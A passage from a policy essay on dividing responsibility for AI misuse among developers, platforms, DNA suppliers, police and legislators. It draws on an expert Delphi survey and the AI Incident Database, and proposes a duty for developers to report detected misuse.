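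**Biological weapons.** The developer is best placed to stop these requests on its own service, because nobody else sees them and punishment comes too late. As with a nerve-agent recipe, it can refuse everyone without knowing their purpose. Vaccine researchers are an exception, because their questions can resemble an attacker's, and vetting makes sense for them. An attacker also needs materials, so companies that make DNA to order can act early too, by checking both the order and the customer. They may catch someone who used a downloaded model with no safeguards. The case for a legal duty is that the developer shouldn't decide alone how much risk is acceptable, since the people who might die have no say in its decisions.

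**Exploits.** The owner of a computer system knows whether they agreed to a test, so an AI developer could ask for proof before its model attacks a live address. Companies that issue security certificates for websites often have applicants show that they control a site by putting a particular file on it, and a developer could require something similar. This doesn't help when the user takes the exploit away, because an exploit for a common program works on every unpatched copy. In that case, the developer has to rely on vetting and monitoring. The program's maker can fix the flaw, which also protects people from attackers who never used the model, so a developer whose model finds a new flaw should tell the maker early.

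**Sexual images.** The provider of an image tool can refuse a request, or ask for evidence of consent, before the picture exists. Early action matters here too, because nobody can reliably recall a picture once it has spread. The abuser is often a classmate or a former partner, so the police have a better chance than with an anonymous gang abroad. It therefore makes sense to rely on both the provider and criminal law from the start. If the abuser runs a downloaded model at home, the provider can't step in, and the victim needs the police and the websites that can take the picture down.

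An influence campaign may deceive people by having one office write 10,000 letters that appear to come from "concerned residents". An AI developer can see the requests for those letters if they all go through its service. But a platform can see that accounts are coordinating their posts, whichever model wrote the text, and can remove them.

For political influence campaigns, the hard question is who has the authority to set the rules. Most people would let a company refuse to help with anthrax, but fewer would let it decide which political arguments are fair, and a company that skews an election by mistake can't rerun it. Legislatures and courts should set these rules, which should preferably address false identities and hidden funding rather than opinions. But when a government runs a campaign against its own citizens, the wrongdoer also has the authority to set the rules, and a developer's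 refusal may be one of the few checks left.

### What 272 experts thought

Experts on AI risk put more of the burden on developers than the table does. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 of them in 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings and reasons, read everyone else's, and may then change their minds. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Participants rated how responsible each of seven kinds of actor was for addressing each of 24 risks, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily"). They rated only risks they knew something about.

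Developers of general-purpose models received a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did for most of them. Users and the affected public received at most a "moderate" rating in the results, but in their discussion Saeri and colleagues group users with actors who bear moderate to high responsibility for many risks.

Three of the 24 risks concern misuse: weapons and cyberattacks; disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Between 84 and 96 participants claimed expertise in each. Saeri and colleagues single out malicious use as an area where the panel agreed that developers are highly responsible. They counted the panel as agreeing if at least 90% of the ratings fell within one point of the median. They add that deployers and users would act too late, or on too small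 a scale, to prevent the most severe harms.

The experts expected some danger to remain even if the responsible parties acted. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks within five years at 21% without further precautions and 12% with "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. A catastrophe here means something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

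These ratings are weaker evidence about requested harm than they look. Participants judged who should *address* a risk, which differs from who is to blame for it. The category "AI user" covers anyone who uses a system without changing it much, so it includes both malicious and honest users, and a moderate average for the group reveals little about either. The categories also group biological weapons with hacking, and fake nudes with scams, although the five tests give different answers for the harms in each pair. The rating also combines who ought to act, who has the skill to act, and who contributes to the harm.

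The panel is skewed toward universities, which employed about 45% of those who named their type of employer, compared with 5% for government and 4% for frontier AI companies. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also worry about it more than their colleagues do. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which precautions would work.

Some of the written comments are more useful than the ratings. One expert on fraud rated governments and regulators as only minimally responsible, reasoning that nobody holds a judge responsible for the crimes that come to court. In this expert's view, a government's job is to make somebody else deal with the fraud. This is a useful distinction between having the authority to prohibit something and being able to prevent it.

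Another participant, writing about discrimination, compared a general-purpose model to a knife. If the law holds manufacturers responsible for stabbings, the participant argued, they will make blunt knives and attackers will use clubs instead. This warning is fair for emails but less convincing for biological weapons, because a developer can restrict a model's help with weapons and leave it fairly useful for other purposes, provided that the request shows its purpose.

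Formal responsibility doesn't give anyone a reason to act. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, says that the people best placed to reduce the risks are not the most likely to suffer from them, and that competition gives laboratories and governments little incentive to slow down. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists remedies commonly used in other industries, including regulation, liability and mandatory insurance.

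### Who responds after an incident

Companies' behavior after incidents suggests that Slattery is right to worry. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm and near misses. It held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports when they downloaded it. Since 2023 its editors have tagged reports that contain a response, to record what developers and deployers say about their own failures. The editors had tagged 163 reports on 48 incidents, but only five of those reports contained an official statement that the developer or deployer had volunteered. The rest mostly contained remarks that journalists or regulators had extracted, or reactions from other people.

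| Who was behind the AI system? | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with a tagged response |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation both developed and deployed it | 45% | 33% |
| Nobody could name the developer or the deployer | 9.4% | 29% |

About 80% of the incidents in the second row involved deepfakes, and the responses came from victims, parents and legislators who were angry that there was nobody to hold responsible. The pattern in the table is the opposite of what one might expect, since a victim who knows the company's name has someone to complain to.

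Fake nudes of female students circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, in 2023. One 14-year-old said she was among more than 30 victims. Parents organised meetings, the school promised to educate students about the misuse of AI, and state legislators promised a new law. The police made less progress because they never recovered the images. Reaching the wrongdoer can be difficult even when the victims and probably the abuser belong to one school. Richards and colleagues also note that the campaign for new laws concentrated on perpetrators and largely ignored the social media companies whose services help them stay anonymous.

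Richards and colleagues found no response from large technology companies to incidents in which another business had deployed their language models. They also saw tentative signs that organisations get more attention than ordinary users. Microsoft published a blog post after one incident that harmed users, but it opened a formal inquiry within a month when the victim was an organisation. If this pattern holds, a woman depicted in a fake nude would get less attention than an organisation.

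The database can't show how often any of this happens. It draws on news reports, almost all in English, and on a few prolific contributors, and a single incident accounts for 28 of the 163 tagged reports. A company may also have fixed a fault without announcing it. Still, the pattern gives little reason to expect that a known company will volunteer an account of what went wrong.

### Sharing responsibility along the supply chain

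If no single party passes all five tests, an obvious answer is to share the responsibility. Reed and colleagues want suppliers to share the duties of a business that uses an agent, because the business can't manage the risks alone. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, or may not know that they have created a risk, and some risks appear only when one company's technology interacts with another's.

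Their proposal deals with agents that do something unexpected. They see no difficulty for regulators when an AI does what its user wanted and expected. That is reasonable when the user is a bank, which must answer for what it requests and can lose its licence. But a thief has no licence or regulator, so giving the user a share of the duty does almost nothing to prevent harm, however guilty the user is. The suppliers then have to do more to prevent it.

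Singhal would extend responsibility to everyone who shaped a model's judgment, but that is an unwieldy way to prevent a specific harm such as a phishing email. Singhal also makes a related, more practical argument. In most institutions, several people look at an important decision, so one can catch another's mistake. But every copy of a model shares the same flaws, so a bad judgment about exploits reaches all its customers at once unless someone downstream catches it. That is a good reason to have a second institution check, even when the developer is careful.

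The standard objection to giving everybody a shared duty is that nobody enforces it. Saeri and colleagues call the result an "accountability sink", a term from the writer Dan Davies. In one case from the incident database, critics accused the magazine Sports Illustrated of publishing AI-generated articles under the names of fake authors. A spokesperson for the publisher said that another company had supplied the articles and given assurances that humans wrote them. In another case, an algorithm for detecting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, and the developer's spokesperson replied that customers could adjust it themselves. No user had requested either harm, but a model developer and a software company could blame each other in the same way if a user requested a phishing kit.

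Saeri and colleagues would leave primary responsibility with developers and governments and treat everyone else as an extra layer of defence. They admit that these two defences could weaken together, since developers under competitive pressure may lobby governments for softer rules. Assigning primary responsibility also isn't enough when the cheapest precaution needs two parties, as with the flag and the held transfer. It seems better to give each party specific tasks than to give them all one general duty, because a regulator can check whether a developer sent a report by a deadline but can do very little with a law that tells everyone to prevent misuse.

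### Handing a case over

A duty to report detected misuse would require the developer, who sees the request, to alert someone who can reach the person making it. Banks in the United States already have a similar duty to report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, generally within 30 days of detecting them. The law protects banks from lawsuits over these reports and forbids them to warn the customer. They file millions of reports a year, which shows that such a duty is workable but can overwhelm the people who have to read the reports.

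For AI misuse, the duty to report could begin when a trained reviewer, not just an automated detector, concludes that a user is probably preparing a serious crime. The developer would send the relevant messages and account details, and the police would need a court order for the rest of the user's history. The deadline might be an hour for an imminent attack and a week for a fraud. Whoever receives the report would also need to acknowledge it, decide by a set date whether to act, and tell the developer whether the suspicion was correct, so that the developer can improve its detection.

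Who should receive a report depends on the harm. If someone seeks a biological weapon, the report should go to the national police. If a user seems to be attacking a particular company, the report should also go to that company, which can disconnect its computers long before anyone makes an arrest. For a fake nude, the platforms where it might appear can block copies. Reports about influence campaigns should go to platforms and, with private details removed, to the public, because a report that goes only to the government is useless if the government is running the campaign.

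A handover prevents harm only if every step works:

$$P_{\text{prevent}} = P_{\text{detect}} \times P_{\text{report}} \times P_{\text{read in time}} \times P_{\text{act}}$$

The share of serious cases that reporting prevents is the product of the chances that each step succeeds, given that the earlier steps did. Suppose the developer detects half of the serious cases and reports 90% of those, the police read 40% of the reports in time, and they act successfully on half of what they read. Reporting then prevents 9% of the serious cases. Now suppose that a harsh penalty for failing to report makes the developer report every case it detects, along with many doubtful ones, and the police manage to read only 20% in time. The share prevented falls to 5%. If the government instead hires enough readers to raise the original 40% to 80%, the share rises to 18%. A legislature that imposes a duty to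 report should therefore pay for people to read the reports, and should penalise careless reporting as well as failure to report.

Banks should also share information with AI developers. A bank that traces a wave of thefts to one phishing email could send the text to developers, who could search their records for the account that requested it. The developers would also learn that the email was used for theft, which the text alone didn't reveal. If the thief used a downloaded model to write the email, no developer will have a record of it, and the bank and the police will have to rely on their own investigations.
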